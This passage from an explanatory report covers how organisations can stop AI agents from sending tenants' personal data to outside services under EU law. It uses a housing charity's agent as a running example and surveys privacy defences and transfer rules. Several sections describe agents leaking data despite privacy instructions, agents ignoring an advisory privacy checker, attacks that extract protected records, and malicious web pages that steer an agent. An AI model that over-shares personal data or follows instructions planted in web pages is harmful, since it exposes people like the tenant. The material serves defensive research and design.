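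The October text matters more for the legal basis. According to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), it adds an article letting organisations rely on legitimate interests to process personal data when they develop or operate an AI system. Many AI companies already rely on that basis for training, so the article would mostly settle a dispute. "Operate" could also cover a charity running an agent. But according to the June draft's explanatory notes, the balancing test and all the GDPR's other principles still apply, so the charity would still have to leave Maria's name out of the search.

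The draft also adds an exception for special category data in AI, limited to "incidental and residual" data that an organisation has tried to keep out. According to the draft's notes, the exception does not cover data that somebody provides to an AI system in deployment, or data that the purpose requires. The charity gave its agent a file containing Maria's diagnosis, so the exception would not apply.

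A less noticed amendment in the June draft could help people like her. Article 25 of the GDPR currently requires controllers to process, by default, only the data necessary for each specific purpose. The amendment would extend that duty to processors, so a company that runs agents for charities would have to build in data minimisation even if its customers never asked for it.

The Vienna-based privacy campaign group noyb calls the Council's position on the package "digital expropriation" and says it creates massive loopholes for AI. By contrast, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) complained in June that the Council was giving more interpretive power to the regulators whose strict readings had made reform necessary. For agents, both may overstate how much would change. Unless Parliament goes much further than the member states, an organisation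 will still have to say what its agent is using people's data for, and send no more than that purpose requires.

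## How can an agent be built to send only what the purpose allows?

Once the charity has stated a purpose, every call the agent writes has to comply with it. The model can apply the purpose itself, a separate check can inspect what the model wrote, or ordinary software can block certain data whatever the model writes. Leaks are generally rarer when less of the control is left to the model, but the stricter methods also hold back data that the task needs. None of the experiments below compares all the methods on the same tasks.

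### Describing a disclosure in five parts

Any check needs a way to describe what a call discloses. Much of the research uses contextual integrity, a theory Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. Under this theory, a flow of data is proper when it fits the norms of the setting in which the person shared the data. Sending a diagnosis to a physiotherapist who needs it can therefore be proper, but sending it to a search company is not.

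Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy in Action*, describe each flow with five parameters. The charity's web search looks like this in their form:

| Parameter | Meaning | The charity's web search |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Where the data comes from | The housing charity, through its agent |
| Recipient | Who receives it | The search company |
| Subject | Whom it is about | Maria K. |
| Type | What kind of information it is | Her name and her diagnosis |
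| Transmission principle | The condition on which it may pass | Maria told the charity about her illness so that it could house her, and has not agreed to a search company knowing |

If the recipient were the physiotherapist and the condition were "with Maria's agreement", the same name and diagnosis would make an ordinary referral.

The charity's tool call included no transmission principle, so whoever builds the check has to supply one. Wang and colleagues offer optional guidelines for the checking model that draw on American rules such as HIPAA, and a European charity would have to write its own. Lahjouji and Colaco mention a position paper's argument that researchers often apply contextual integrity to language models in ways that depart from the theory. Still, the five parameters make a good checklist, because a rule that covers only the type of data, such as "never send a diagnosis",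 would block the referral as well as the search.

### Privacy instructions in the prompt

The easiest method is to add a few sentences to the system prompt. In the tests described earlier, such instructions helped some models a lot and others hardly at all, and the problem persists in newer models.

In *PiSAs*, Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026) gave eight recent models workplace decisions to make and strongly instructed them to protect privacy. In one task, the agent decides whether a hospital patient can go home. The team has told it some facts that should affect the decision and some that should not. The agent first summarises the relevant facts, then decides from that summary alone. The table shows the results for a single agent with access to all the information.

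| Model | Improper details in the summary | Needed facts in the summary | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.3% | 90.6% | 76.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.8% | 97.0% | 73.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 36.5% | 97.9% | 78.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.1% | 98.0% | 70.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40.3% | 98.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.0% | 94.2% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 43.0% | 94.6% | 65.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 49.5% | 96.7% | 61.5% |

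An improper detail counted if it appeared in at least one of three runs, so the rates for a single run would be lower. The summaries stayed inside the workplace, so the rates are a poor estimate of what the same models would send to an outside company.

The totals combine very different rates for different kinds of detail. GPT-5.6 Sol included only 0.2% of the personal details unrelated to the task, but 35.7% of the private details attached to a needed fact, such as the medical reason for an absence, and 42.9% of the facts that seemed relevant but should not have affected the decision. Maria's diagnosis is risky for the same reason.

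Like the Meta team, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o recognised private information when asked but often leaked it when acting, even when the prompt told it to protect privacy. The reasoning the model wrote before a leak rarely mentioned privacy. In one example, it wrote, "All information is relevant, I'm gonna draft an email now". The privacy instruction was in the context, but nothing made the model apply it when it wrote the message.

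### Checking each flow before sending

PrivacyChecker, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, adds the missing step. Before the agent acts, the prompt has the model:

1. list every flow of information that the action would create, with its five parameters;
2. judge whether each flow is appropriate, answering yes or no with a short reason;
3. write the message, leaving out or generalising whatever it judged improper.

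On 493 PrivacyLens tasks, GPT-4o's leak rate fell from 33.1% with a privacy prompt to 8.3% with PrivacyChecker, and DeepSeek-R1's fell from 36.1% to 7.3%. Qwen3-8B, a small model, improved less, from 39.8% to 24.2%. Qwen3-14B's leak rate nearly doubled, from 15.9% to 30.6%, when it had to judge without writing its judgments out.

Wang and colleagues read the 36 leaks that remained with DeepSeek-R1. In 18, the model had wrongly judged the flow to be acceptable. In 11, it had correctly judged the flow unacceptable but included the data anyway. It overlooked the flow in three, and the other four were due to unreliable scoring.

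The method also works less well on longer tasks. With OpenAI's o3 model and working Gmail and Notion tools, PrivacyChecker cut the leak rate from 26.3% to between 5.3% and 8.7%, depending on where the researchers installed it. In 36 harder cases, each with three tools and agents that wrote to each other, the rate fell only from 28.6% to 16.7%.

Wang and colleagues consider the loss of usefulness minimal, since GPT-4o's helpfulness score fell only from 2.69 to 2.45 out of 3. Gupta and colleagues found a larger loss: PrivacyChecker reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's improper details from 24.8% to about 6%, but the share of needed facts in the summary fell from 97.0% to 77.9%. The two findings are compatible, because an email can score well for helpfulness and still omit a needed fact. An email to the charity, for example, might omit that Maria uses a wheelchair.

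PrivacyChecker can also run as a separate tool that the agent has to consult before it sends an email. But Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* that the tool's verdict is only advice, so the agent can ignore it and send the message anyway.

### Rewriting the arguments

A stricter system that blocked every call containing sensitive data would be nearly useless. When Li and Xu tried this with their own blocking version of PrivacyChecker, only 3% of tasks got through. (The original PrivacyChecker edits messages, so the figure doesn't apply to it.) Their program, ToolMinimize, instead changes a call's arguments after the model writes them and before the call is sent.

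Take a user who asks about the weather near their oncologist at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York. The model puts the hospital's name and full address in the location field. ToolMinimize then works in four stages:

1. **Classify.** Text patterns and a list of sensitive facilities pick out a health-related name, a street address and a postcode.
2. **Score.** The program calculates the privacy cost, here 4 + 3 + 3 = 10 points.
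3. **Analyse.** The tool's schema makes the location compulsory, but a note in it states that a city is precise enough.
4. **Rewrite.** The location becomes "New York, NY", and the cost falls to 0.

The last stage can use four operations. Removal deletes an optional field, and generalisation makes a value less precise. Truncation shortens a value, such as a postcode or a pair of coordinates. Substitution replaces a value with an invented one in the right format, such as a dummy email address. Substitution suits a field that a tool requires but never uses, but it would be dangerous in Maria's referral note, where an invented date of birth could match another patient.

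On 307 calls from three live models, ToolMinimize cut the privacy cost by between 81% and 92%, usually in under two milliseconds. On tools from 25 public MCP servers, whose schemas had no notes about what was necessary, the reduction was 79%. Like Li and Xu's scoring, ToolMinimize treats everything in a necessary field as needed, so it leaves the body of an email unchanged. Having a language model judge each detail in such fields raised the reduction on live calls to between 85% and 96%, but added about 0.8 seconds per call.

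These percentages cover only the data that the classifier detected. In its standard form, it found 43.5% of direct identifiers, such as phone numbers and email addresses, and 73.9% with added software for recognising names. A charity can do better for its own tenants by having its software search each outgoing call for the exact details it already holds, such as Maria's name, address and date of birth. That search could still miss a paraphrase of her diagnosis.

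Li and Xu also report that every rewritten call remained valid, by which they mean only that the arguments still fitted the schema. When they ran 20 tasks against mock services, 16 gave equivalent results. The four failures were all map tasks in which the program had removed an address that the tool needed. A note in the schema would have prevented these failures, and Li and Xu estimate that writing one takes 5 to 15 minutes per tool. The charity should probably write these notes itself, since a tool provider that wants more data could mark every field as necessary. ToolMinimize flags schemas that do this.

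### Keeping data away from the agent

An agent cannot send data it never received, so one approach is to limit what it receives. In *AirGapAgent* (2024), Bagdasarian, Yi and colleagues describe a system that separates the user's data from the outside party and uses a component called the minimiser to select the data the task needs. The system scored about 90% on both privacy and usefulness, even when the outside party tried to manipulate the conversation. Similar attempts cut an ordinary agent's privacy score by about half. However, the minimiser is itself a language model, and the paper leaves open whether it can give a meaningful guarantee.

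A simpler version would be enough for a charity with an orderly database. Its software could give the agent only a district and a specialism from the file. The AEPD calls this the "need to know" principle, and applies it to single steps as well as whole tasks. For example, an agent needs the recipient's name when it sends an email but not when it checks the grammar, and it has no reason to analyse the text when sending. Caseworkers' free-text notes are harder to handle, because somebody has to find and label the sensitive parts first.

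The drawback is that an agent can't use a fact it doesn't have. Gupta and colleagues measured this by giving each member of a team a separate agent that saw only that person's information and had to ask the others for the rest. Across the eight models, improper details fell from an average of 36.8% to 19.0%. But GPT-5.6 Sol gathered only 53.9% of the needed facts, down from 97.0% when one agent saw everything.

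Adding partly shared memory brought back some of those facts, but also let more data reach agents whose users should not have seen it. Without memory, 15% to 28% of the details that the researchers had marked as off limits to a person reached that person's agent, depending on the privacy instructions, and with memory, 36% to 50% did. If the charity closes Maria's file to the agent but leaves her diagnosis in the agent's saved notes, it has done little to protect that information.

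### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data and has software outside the model enforce where labelled data may go. Shim and colleagues built a system of this kind called FlowSeal. It has three labels, in ascending order: low for outside destinations, agent for the agent's own working material, and high for protected records. Two rules pass the labels on:

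- When the agent reads something, its context takes the higher of the two labels: label(context) = max(label(context), label(record)).
- Anything the agent derives from several sources, such as a summary, takes the highest label among them.

Under a third rule, the agent may send content *c* to destination *d* only if label(*c*) ≤ label(*d*) or a separate check finds the content safe.

In Maria's case, the agent opens her file, which has a high label, so the agent's context gets a high label too. The search query it writes inherits that label. The search company's label is low, so the software stops the call and passes the query to the checker. The checker is a fresh call to a language model that receives only the protected records and the proposed text, and returns SAFE or BLOCKED. If Maria agrees to a disclosure, the system raises the recipient's label for the records it covers.

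Shim and colleagues prove that protected data can reach an unauthorised recipient in this system only if the checker makes a mistake. That is a large exception, because the checker is a language model. The system improves on PrivacyChecker because the agent can't skip the check or ignore the result, and the checker never reads the conversation in which someone may have misled the agent.

The researchers tested FlowSeal against eight attacks that try to persuade an agent to reveal private records. Between 0% and 3.3% of the protected items leaked. On harmless requests, the agent succeeded 72.4% of the time, against 75.9% with the best of five other defences. When the researchers switched off the software that intercepts calls, leakage under one of the attacks rose from 0.5% to 28.4%. Removing the agent's instructions about the system instead raised leakage to 8.8%, so instructions still help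 when the software is running. FlowSeal added about two cents to each run and made it 37% slower.

In a smaller test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, one attack extracted 34.7% of the protected items from an agent using PrivacyChecker and none from an agent using FlowSeal.

These figures come from people trying to extract data, not from ordinary errands like Maria's. The harmless requests required no private data, but a referral does. Shim and colleagues tested legitimate requests for protected records, with the data's owner agreeing whenever the agent asked. FlowSeal's agent delivered only 32.7% of the items, while the four other defences delivered between 61% and 86%. The paper attributes the gap to FlowSeal's agent asking for consent less often. But it still asked 0.71 times per run on average, compared with about once for the others, so this seems unlikely to be the whole explanation.

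FlowSeal's checker, if applied strictly, would also block a search that identifies nobody. It is instructed to block anything derived directly or indirectly from a protected record, and "neurological physiotherapist" derives from Maria's diagnosis. The charity would need an explicit exception that lets the agent release a specialism from a fixed list, provided that nothing in the call identifies the tenant.

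Lahjouji and Colaco nevertheless recommend information-flow control to anyone who can adopt only one advanced method. It is the only method in their survey that covers both leaks that build up over several steps and conclusions someone can draw over a whole session. They rate it "emerging", whereas they rate access control "mature".

### Instructions hidden in web pages

When an agent reads a malicious web page like the one in OpenAI's example, the page's text enters the same context as the charity's privacy instruction, and the model may follow the page instead. Software that blocks tenant data from being sent to unlisted recipients does so however persuasive the page is.

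This is a strong reason to enforce the policy outside the model, but FlowSeal's results are not evidence for it because Shim and colleagues excluded such attacks from their tests. Lahjouji and Colaco describe other designs that address these attacks more directly, including one that derives the permitted data flows from a trusted plan and blocks all others.

### The AEPD's technical measures

A small charity is unlikely to build an information-flow system, but much of what the AEPD recommends is within its reach or its supplier's:

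- **A catalogue of permitted services.** The agent can call only the services on the list, and each kind of task can have a shorter list of its own. The unknown booking plugin would have failed here. The catalogue also stops calls to services that the model has made up.
- **Fixed formats for arguments.** A tool that accepts a specialism, a district and a date leaves the model nowhere to put a diagnosis.
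- **Filters on outgoing data.** Text patterns or a small language model inspect what the agent exchanges with outsiders at each step, and can remove data or raise an alert.
- **Human approval.** A person confirms calls to tools that could do more harm. Where necessary, the user also has to take an express action before data goes to a third party.
- **Automatic cut-offs.** The system stops the agent when it does something abnormal, such as opening files in bulk.

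These measures control single calls, but an agent can also drift into a new task. Keivan Navaie, a former adviser to the ICO, gives an example in an opinion piece for the IAPP. A user asks an agent to book a follow-up with a doctor. The agent finds a mention of diabetes in an attached note and labels the mailbox "endocrinology" to help with future sorting. Navaie proposes a "purpose lock", under which the system records the agent's goal, checks any proposal to widen it, and then blocks the change, asks for new consent or refers the matter to a person. The lock depends on the system detecting a change of goal, which would be easy for a new type of task and much harder for a slight extension of the old one.

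The AEPD also adopts the Rule of 2, which began in 2021 as a security rule for web browsers. Applied to agents, it concerns three capabilities:

1. processing information from uncontrolled sources;
2. accessing sensitive information;
3. acting automatically.

An agent should never be able to read untrusted content, access sensitive data and act without human approval all at once. The AEPD's example is an agent that reads any incoming email, can open the user's sensitive files without restriction, and replies by itself. The charity's agent also combines all three, since it reads search results, opens tenant files and sends referral notes. The charity could require a person to approve the agent's actions, restrict the agent to sources whose integrity and security the charity can guarantee, or keep sensitive data away from it.

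The AEPD describes the rule as a minimum focused on cybersecurity. The rule does not prevent over-sharing. An agent could comply by reading only the charity's own files and still put Maria's diagnosis into a web search.

### Why frequent approval requests lose their value

If a person had to approve every call, the caseworker could in theory have stopped all three disclosures, but the number of calls makes careful review difficult. According to Li and Xu, a single request involves 5 to 20 tool calls, so a caseworker who gives the agent ten tasks a day would face 50 to 200 approvals. At 20 seconds each, 200 approvals would take more than an hour, and 20 seconds is little time to decide whether a physiotherapist needs a date of birth.

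Sending only suspicious calls for approval can still produce mostly false alarms. ToolMinimize's classifier raised a false alarm on 4 of 20 harmless inputs. If other controls had already removed most problems, leaving only 2 improper calls in 100, the same false-alarm rate would give the caseworker about 20 harmless requests for every 2 improper ones, and she would soon learn that approving is nearly always right.

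The AEPD calls this danger automation bias, the tendency to trust what a machine proposes. It expects a person who supervises an agent to have the authority to overrule it, suitable training, independence from pressure, the necessary information, and enough time for each decision. The guidance does not measure how quickly attention declines, and none of the experiments above tested how carefully people read approval requests. The argument therefore rests on arithmetic and a well-known human tendency, but a caseworker with 200 requests a day seems unlikely to meet the AEPD's conditions.

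Software should settle the routine cases, and a person should approve only the few that need judgment. The AEPD suggests requiring approval for high-impact actions, irreversible ones such as sending communications, and unusual behaviour. A useful approval request would show the caseworker the recipient and the exact text, which a prompt like "Allow booking tool?" does not.

### Maria K.'s calls under a written policy

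Suppose the charity adopts the following policy for "arranging healthcare appointments that a tenant has asked for":

1. While the agent searches the web, it cannot open tenant files. It receives only a specialism, a district and a range of dates.
2. Map requests start from a central point in the district. A caseworker can release the exact address if the route from the tenant's door matters.
3. Bookings go only through services in the charity's catalogue, with the tenant's name and the charity's telephone number.
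4. The diagnosis, and the date of birth if the practice needs it, go straight to the practice that will treat the tenant.
5. A caseworker approves each booking and each disclosure of health data, after the tenant has agreed to the named recipient.
6. Software outside the model blocks everything else.

The caseworker picks the specialism from a list, so the model never has to work it out from the diagnosis. The agent then fills in a form instead of writing a free-text query:

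```json
{
  "specialism": "neurological physiotherapy",
  "district": "Northgate",
  "from": "2026-12-07",
  "to": "2026-12-11"
}
```

The charity's software turns these values into a search query. The three calls change as follows:

| Call | Removed | Replaced | Needs approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Name and diagnosis | Free text becomes a specialism, a district and dates | Nothing |
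| Map request | Full address | The starting point becomes the centre of the district | The exact address, if the route from her door matters |
| Referral note | Date of birth and diagnosis | The unknown plugin becomes a service from the catalogue | The booking in Maria's name, and separately any health data for the practice |

Under the strict reading used to score the original calls, none of the new calls contains an unneeded detail. The caseworker reads one or two requests instead of one for every call. The booking form has fixed fields, so the charity's software can fill in Maria's name without sending it to the model provider.

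The policy also satisfies the Rule of 2 because it splits the task. The agent that reads the open web has no tenant data, and nothing goes out in Maria's name until a caseworker approves it.

Maria may have to wait longer, though. If she doesn't answer her phone, the booking stops until she does. If no service in the catalogue has a free appointment this week, the agent can only give the caseworker a list of practices and telephone numbers to ring.

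## How can an agent take account of the countries involved?

The charity's policy now limits what the agent sends and which services it may use, but not which countries the data may go to. Chapter V of the GDPR restricts international transfers of personal data, in addition to the rules for any disclosure inside Europe. So the charity could have a good reason to send Maria's exact address to a mapping company, send nothing else, and still break the law because the company is in the United States.

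### When a tool call is an international transfer

The GDPR doesn't define a transfer. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) filled the gap with the EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2021 on the Interplay between the application of Article 3* (2023), under which a transfer has to meet three criteria:

1. The GDPR applies to a controller or processor (the exporter) for the processing in question.
2. The exporter sends the data to a different controller or processor (the importer), or makes it available in some other way.
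3. The importer is outside the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. It doesn't matter whether the GDPR also applies to the importer.

The map request meets all three. The web search does too, if the company that receives the query is outside the EEA. Nobody can tell whether the referral note does, because the plugin's directory entry doesn't list a country.

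The agent doesn't count as a separate party. In one of the EDPB's examples, an employee of a Polish company opens the company's database from a laptop abroad. This isn't a transfer, because the employee is part of the company, but sending the data to another company there would be. Likewise, the charity makes no transfer when its agent moves Maria's file between the charity's own machines, but it may make one when the agent calls somebody else's service.

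The EDPB treats showing personal data on a support engineer's screen in another country as a transfer, so a service that stores everything in Frankfurt may still involve one. If the charity uses the European subsidiary of an American company, and nobody outside the EU can open the data, there is no transfer. But an American authority might later order the subsidiary to hand the data over, and the charity has to consider that risk before it hires the subsidiary.

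### Data that people send abroad themselves

Suppose a woman in Italy books a hotel room in New York. The hotel receives the same data whether she fills in the form on its own website or books through a travel agency in the EEA. The EDPB counts only the second as a transfer, which the agency makes when it passes her details to the hotel.

Chapter V of the GDPR puts duties on exporters that are controllers or processors. People are neither for their own data, so the chapter doesn't apply when they send it abroad themselves. The GDPR may still protect them, depending on who receives the data. A foreign shop that targets European customers has to follow the GDPR for what it collects from them, but a New York hotel that neither targets nor monitors people in Europe does not.

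The guidelines do not cover the case where her own AI agent fills in the form. If she names the hotel and the agent only types, the answer should probably stay the same. If a company runs the agent on its servers and the agent picks the hotel, the company looks more like the travel agency. A footnote in the guidelines supports this view. It treats the website's operator, not the visitor, as the sender of data transmitted through cookies, even though the data leaves from the visitor's own browser.

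The EU's General Court, which sits below the Court of Justice, reasoned similarly about a login button. Thomas Bindl, who lives in Germany, registered for an event through a European Commission website and chose "Sign in with Facebook". His IP address went to Meta in the United States. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *The General Court orders the Commission to pay damages to a visitor* (2025), the General Court attributed the transfer to the Commission because its link had created the conditions for it, and awarded Bindl €400. The court rejected his claim about another connection, which had reached American servers because he had made a technical adjustment so that he appeared to be in the United States.

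The case arose under the separate regulation for EU institutions, and both sides appealed. *Appeal brought by Mr Thomas Bindl against the judgment* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) records that Bindl appealed in March 2025. *Misapplied GDPR rules are focus of EU Commission's appeal to top court* (Tar, 2025) reports that the Commission argued in its appeal that the General Court had misapplied the tests for a transfer.

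If the reasoning survives, it is bad for agent companies. A company that offers a directory of foreign plugins and lets its agent choose among them has done more to cause a transfer than the Commission did with its button. A user who installs a particular foreign plugin and tells the agent to use it is more like Bindl when he adjusted his settings.

Maria's daughter can't rely on the rule about people's own data, because the data is her mother's. But if the household exemption covers her, she isn't an exporter. The agent company can be one, and whether it is a controller or a processor matters less here, because the EDPB accepts that either can be an exporter. Even a company in San Francisco can be an exporter if it offers its agent to people in Europe. Sending Maria's address to a mapping company in the same city would then be an international transfer.

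### Which routes can be ready in advance

An exporter needs one of the routes that Chapter V permits. Some of these routes suit an agent that finds services as it works much better than others.

| Route | What it involves | Can it be ready before the agent finds a new service? |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy decision | The European Commission has found that a country protects personal data well enough | Yes, if the agent's software knows the country |
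| Standard contractual clauses | Exporter and importer sign terms that the Commission has published, and the exporter assesses the law in the importer's country | Only for services the charity has already dealt with |
| Binding corporate rules | A group of companies adopts rules for transfers among its own members | Not for an outside service |
| Code of conduct or certification | The importer has joined an approved scheme and made binding commitments | In principle, if the software can check membership |
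| Exceptions in Article 49 | Explicit consent, a necessary contract and a few other situations | No, because somebody has to judge each case |

An adequacy decision is the easiest basis for a transfer for software to apply. *Explaining data adequacy* (Rijo, 2026) gives the standard as protection "essentially equivalent" to EU law. Japan and South Korea are among the countries with such decisions. A decision can also cover just one sector or one group of companies, so a list of country names isn't quite enough.

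If a plugin operator included standard contractual clauses in its terms, the charity's software could accept them in a second. The assessment is harder to automate, because the exporter has to consider whether the law of the importer's country would let the authorities read the data, and whether encryption or some other measure would help. A charity could prepare assessments for several countries in advance, but would still need to know which surveillance laws cover the particular company. The clauses the Commission published in 2021 are also meant for importers that are not subject to the GDPR, and a foreign plugin operator that targets European customers may already be subject to it. The EDPB noted in 2023 that the Commission was developing another set for that situation.

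The exceptions are narrower than they sound. A hotel in New York can't hold a room without the guest's name, so sending the name there is necessary for the booking. Maria's physiotherapist will be in her own district and can be reached by telephone, so her diagnosis doesn't need to cross a border. Her explicit consent could cover the transfer instead, but only if somebody had first told her about the risks of sending her data to that country, which nobody could do for the plugin.

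According to the AEPD, if an agent causes additional transfers, the organisation needs a Chapter V safeguard for them and has to record the countries. If it can't provide that safeguard, it should consider redesigning the agent or choosing another.

### The EU-US Data Privacy Framework in December 2026

The most convenient route for the mapping company is the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, a 2023 adequacy decision that covers only American companies that have joined it and publicly committed to its rules. Duball (2026), in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*, reports that it had more than 3,700 participants in November. It remains in force, so the charity can use it today. However, the Court of Justice struck down two predecessors, Safe Harbor in 2015 and Privacy Shield in 2020, because American surveillance did not meet EU standards for privacy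 and redress (WilmerHale, *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework*, 2025).

The challenge now before the Court comes from Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament. He lost in the General Court in September 2025 and appealed the following month. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe against the judgment* (2025) sets out four grounds:

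- The rules for appointing and dismissing judges of the American Data Protection Review Court, which hears complaints about surveillance, do not make it independent.
- No law established that court in the way EU law requires.
- American agencies may collect data in bulk without prior authorisation from a judge or an independent authority.
- The US president may secretly add to the purposes of bulk collection.

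The Court had not ruled by mid-November 2026, and a newer problem had appeared. On 29 June the US Supreme Court decided in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may remove members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. This is a problem because the FTC enforces the framework against companies, and EU law requires independent oversight of data protection. In *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, noyb counts 259 references to the FTC in the adequacy decision and concludes that the whole structure has collapsed. The group's honorary chair, Max Schrems, brought the cases that ended both earlier frameworks and was drafting another case in August.

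American and European officials disagree with noyb. According to Duball, the American official in charge of the framework sees no practical change in the FTC's role. Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission said the ruling mainly concerns the commercial side of the framework, not government access, and does not affect the other transfer tools. European data protection authorities had asked the Commission in July for a review, and Klingvall said the assessment was ongoing.

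Klingvall's point about other tools holds for the *Slaughter* ruling but would hold less well if Latombe won. His grounds about surveillance concern safeguards that exporters also rely on when they assess American law for standard contractual clauses. A charity that switched to the clauses after such a judgment would have to redo its assessment, perhaps with a worse result. The charity should therefore store the route for each company in a table rather than build "United States: allowed" into the agent's code, so that one change to the table takes effect on every later call.

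### Several countries' laws at once

The GDPR is rarely the only law involved. Suppose a company in Berlin runs an agent for a customer in Shanghai, and the agent calls a service in California. The GDPR applies because the company is established in Germany, wherever the customer lives. Chinese law may also apply because the company serves somebody in China. The Californian service has to follow American law when it handles the data, and a server in a fourth country would expose the data to that country's authorities. Permission under one of these laws doesn't count under the others.

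The US Justice Department's rule on bulk sensitive data, in force since April 2025, is meant to protect national security rather than privacy. It restricts American companies and individuals from giving certain data about Americans to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela, or to people and companies with close links to them. The rule bans selling them such data, and allows hiring them as suppliers with access to it only under set security requirements. These restrictions apply even if the patient consents, or if the data is encrypted or has names removed.

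For health data, the rule applies once the data covers more than 10,000 Americans within twelve months. One referral note would be far below that, but an American clinic chain whose agents all use the same Chinese-owned booking plugin could pass the threshold without any single call looking unusual. The chain's software would have to count patients across calls. It would also need a record of who owns the plugin, because the rule covers a company in Singapore if a Chinese company owns half of it.

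China's Personal Information Protection Law also restricts exports. An organisation that sends personal data abroad generally needs a government security assessment, an approved standard contract or a certification. Since March 2024, most organisations have been exempt if they export data on fewer than 100,000 people a year, but that exemption does not cover sensitive data, which includes health data. Exporting a single diagnosis can therefore require a contract or certification. Exports necessary for a contract with the person, such as a flight or hotel booking, are exempt. The law also requires the organisation to tell people the foreign recipient's name and contact details, so an agent in Shanghai that picks a plugin partway through a task would have the same difficulty as Maria's.

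### What the agent knows about a service

To apply any of these rules, the charity's software needs five facts before it makes a call. An agent that has just discovered a tool has few of them.

| Fact | Why it matters | What the agent usually has |
|---|---|---|
| The recipient's legal entity, with its country and owner | Decides whether there is a transfer and which route is open | A product name and a web address |
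| Where the servers are, and who can open the data from elsewhere | Remote access can be a transfer too | At most a sentence in a privacy policy |
| Onward recipients | A subcontractor may be in another country | Sometimes a list on the company's website |
| The category of data | Health data faces stricter rules | Field names in the schema, though a free-text field can contain anything |
| Where the data subject is | Can bring in another country's law | The charity's own file |

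The Model Context Protocol gives an agent little information about the countries involved. In the November 2025 version of its specification, a server could provide its name, version and website, and hints about its tools, such as whether a tool only reads data. The specification had no standard field for the operator's legal name, country, server locations or subcontractors. Developers can add their own fields, but a country that an operator declares for itself is unverified. The privacy policies that OpenAI and Anthropic require from developers in their directories may contain some of this information, but in prose that somebody has to read and that the operator can change.

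Looking up the server's internet address is not enough, because it shows only where one connection ends. The Commission's website used an Amazon network that sends visitors to a nearby server, and one of Bindl's connections went to Munich while another went to the United States. For the Munich connection, the Commission could rely on its contract with Amazon, which required the data to stay in Europe.

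The charity, or the supplier of its agent, therefore has to keep the facts itself. Navaie's opinion piece for the IAPP, in which an agent calls a translation service outside the EEA to understand one Italian phrase, recommends a register that records cross-border flows and links them to transfer tools checked in advance. An entry for the mapping company could look like this:

```json
{
  "tool": "map_distance",
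  "legal_entity": "Example Maps, Inc.",
  "country": "US",
  "owner_country": "US",
  "data_accessible_from": ["US", "IE"],
  "onward_recipients": [],
  "permitted_data": ["address"],
  "transfer_route": "EU-US Data Privacy Framework",
  "checked_on": "2026-12-01",
  "check_again_by": "2027-03-01"
}
```

The last two lines matter because companies move servers and change subcontractors. Navaie recommends that contracts specify what happens to the transfer arrangements when a supplier's locations change.

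### A rule with four outcomes

With such a register, the charity's software can settle most calls without asking the model or the caseworker. It goes through these conditions in order and stops at the one that fits:

1. The call contains no personal data: **allow**.
2. The register does not show who the recipient is, which country it is in, or where the data goes next: **refuse**.
3. Every country the data would reach is in the EEA or has a valid route for this kind of data, and no other applicable law forbids the call: **allow**.
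4. A service in the catalogue can do the same job and would meet the third condition: **use the regional service**.
5. An exception might apply, such as explicit consent: **ask a person**.
6. None of the above: **refuse**.

"Allow" settles only the question of countries. The call still has to serve the charity's purpose, contain nothing unnecessary and have a legal basis.

The result for the map request depends on what the charity has found out about the company. If the agent sends only the centre of Maria's district, with nothing that links the request to her, the software allows it under the first condition. Her full address needs more:

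| What the register shows about the US mapping company | Result for Maria's full address |
|---|---|
| It participates in the Data Privacy Framework, and its subcontractors are known and covered | Allow |
| It has signed standard contractual clauses, and the charity's assessment is up to date | Allow |
| It has no valid route, but the catalogue includes a European map service | Use the European service |
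| It has no valid route, and no other service can check the path from her door | Ask a person, who would need Maria's explicit consent |
| It has no entry | Refuse |

If the Court of Justice annuls the framework, someone at the charity deletes one route from the register, and the next request goes to the European map service.

The booking plugin fails the second condition, so the software does not send the referral note. It would block the note even if the operator later turned out to be in Portugal, where no transfer would have taken place. This default will disadvantage some small developers who have simply not filled in a form. But the charity has to be able to show that its transfers are lawful, and it can't do that if it doesn't know which country the data is going to.

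Asking the caseworker "Send to this service, country unknown?" would not help much either, because she doesn't know the country. It is better for someone with time to find the operator, read its terms and add it to the register. Meanwhile, the agent can use another service from the catalogue.

### Why the model should not work out the law itself

The main privacy tests for agents don't show whether a developer could skip the register and rely on the model to identify which law applies. *PrivacyLens*, AgentDAM and TOP-Bench measure what agents reveal, and none tests whether a model can identify the country whose law governs a call.

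Missing facts are a bigger problem with relying on current models than legal mistakes. The models may well be more accurate on transfer law than most caseworkers, but even one that can recite all of Chapter V can't tell where the plugin's operator is from a product name and a description in good German. Its guess may sound as certain as an answer based on a contract.

The operator also writes that description, and any claim in it, such as "GDPR-compliant, hosted in Frankfurt", goes straight into the model's context whether or not it is true. The law can also change after training. A model trained on 2025 information about the Data Privacy Framework would have no information about the *Slaughter* ruling unless someone supplied it, and an annulment could immediately make its answer wrong. Even if the model answers correctly, the agent might not act on that answer, as GPT-4o's results in the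 AgentDAM tests showed.

Models can still save the charity a lot of work before any call takes place. A model could read a hundred privacy policies, pull out each company's name, country and subcontractors, and draft the register entries for a person to check against the contracts.

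## How should accountability be divided, and what records does it need?

Suppose the charity had no policy or register, and Maria has found out that its agent sent the referral note to the unknown plugin. She wants to know who is accountable, and accountability here covers four separate obligations.

| Obligation | Who owes it | To whom | What has to be shown |
|---|---|---|---|
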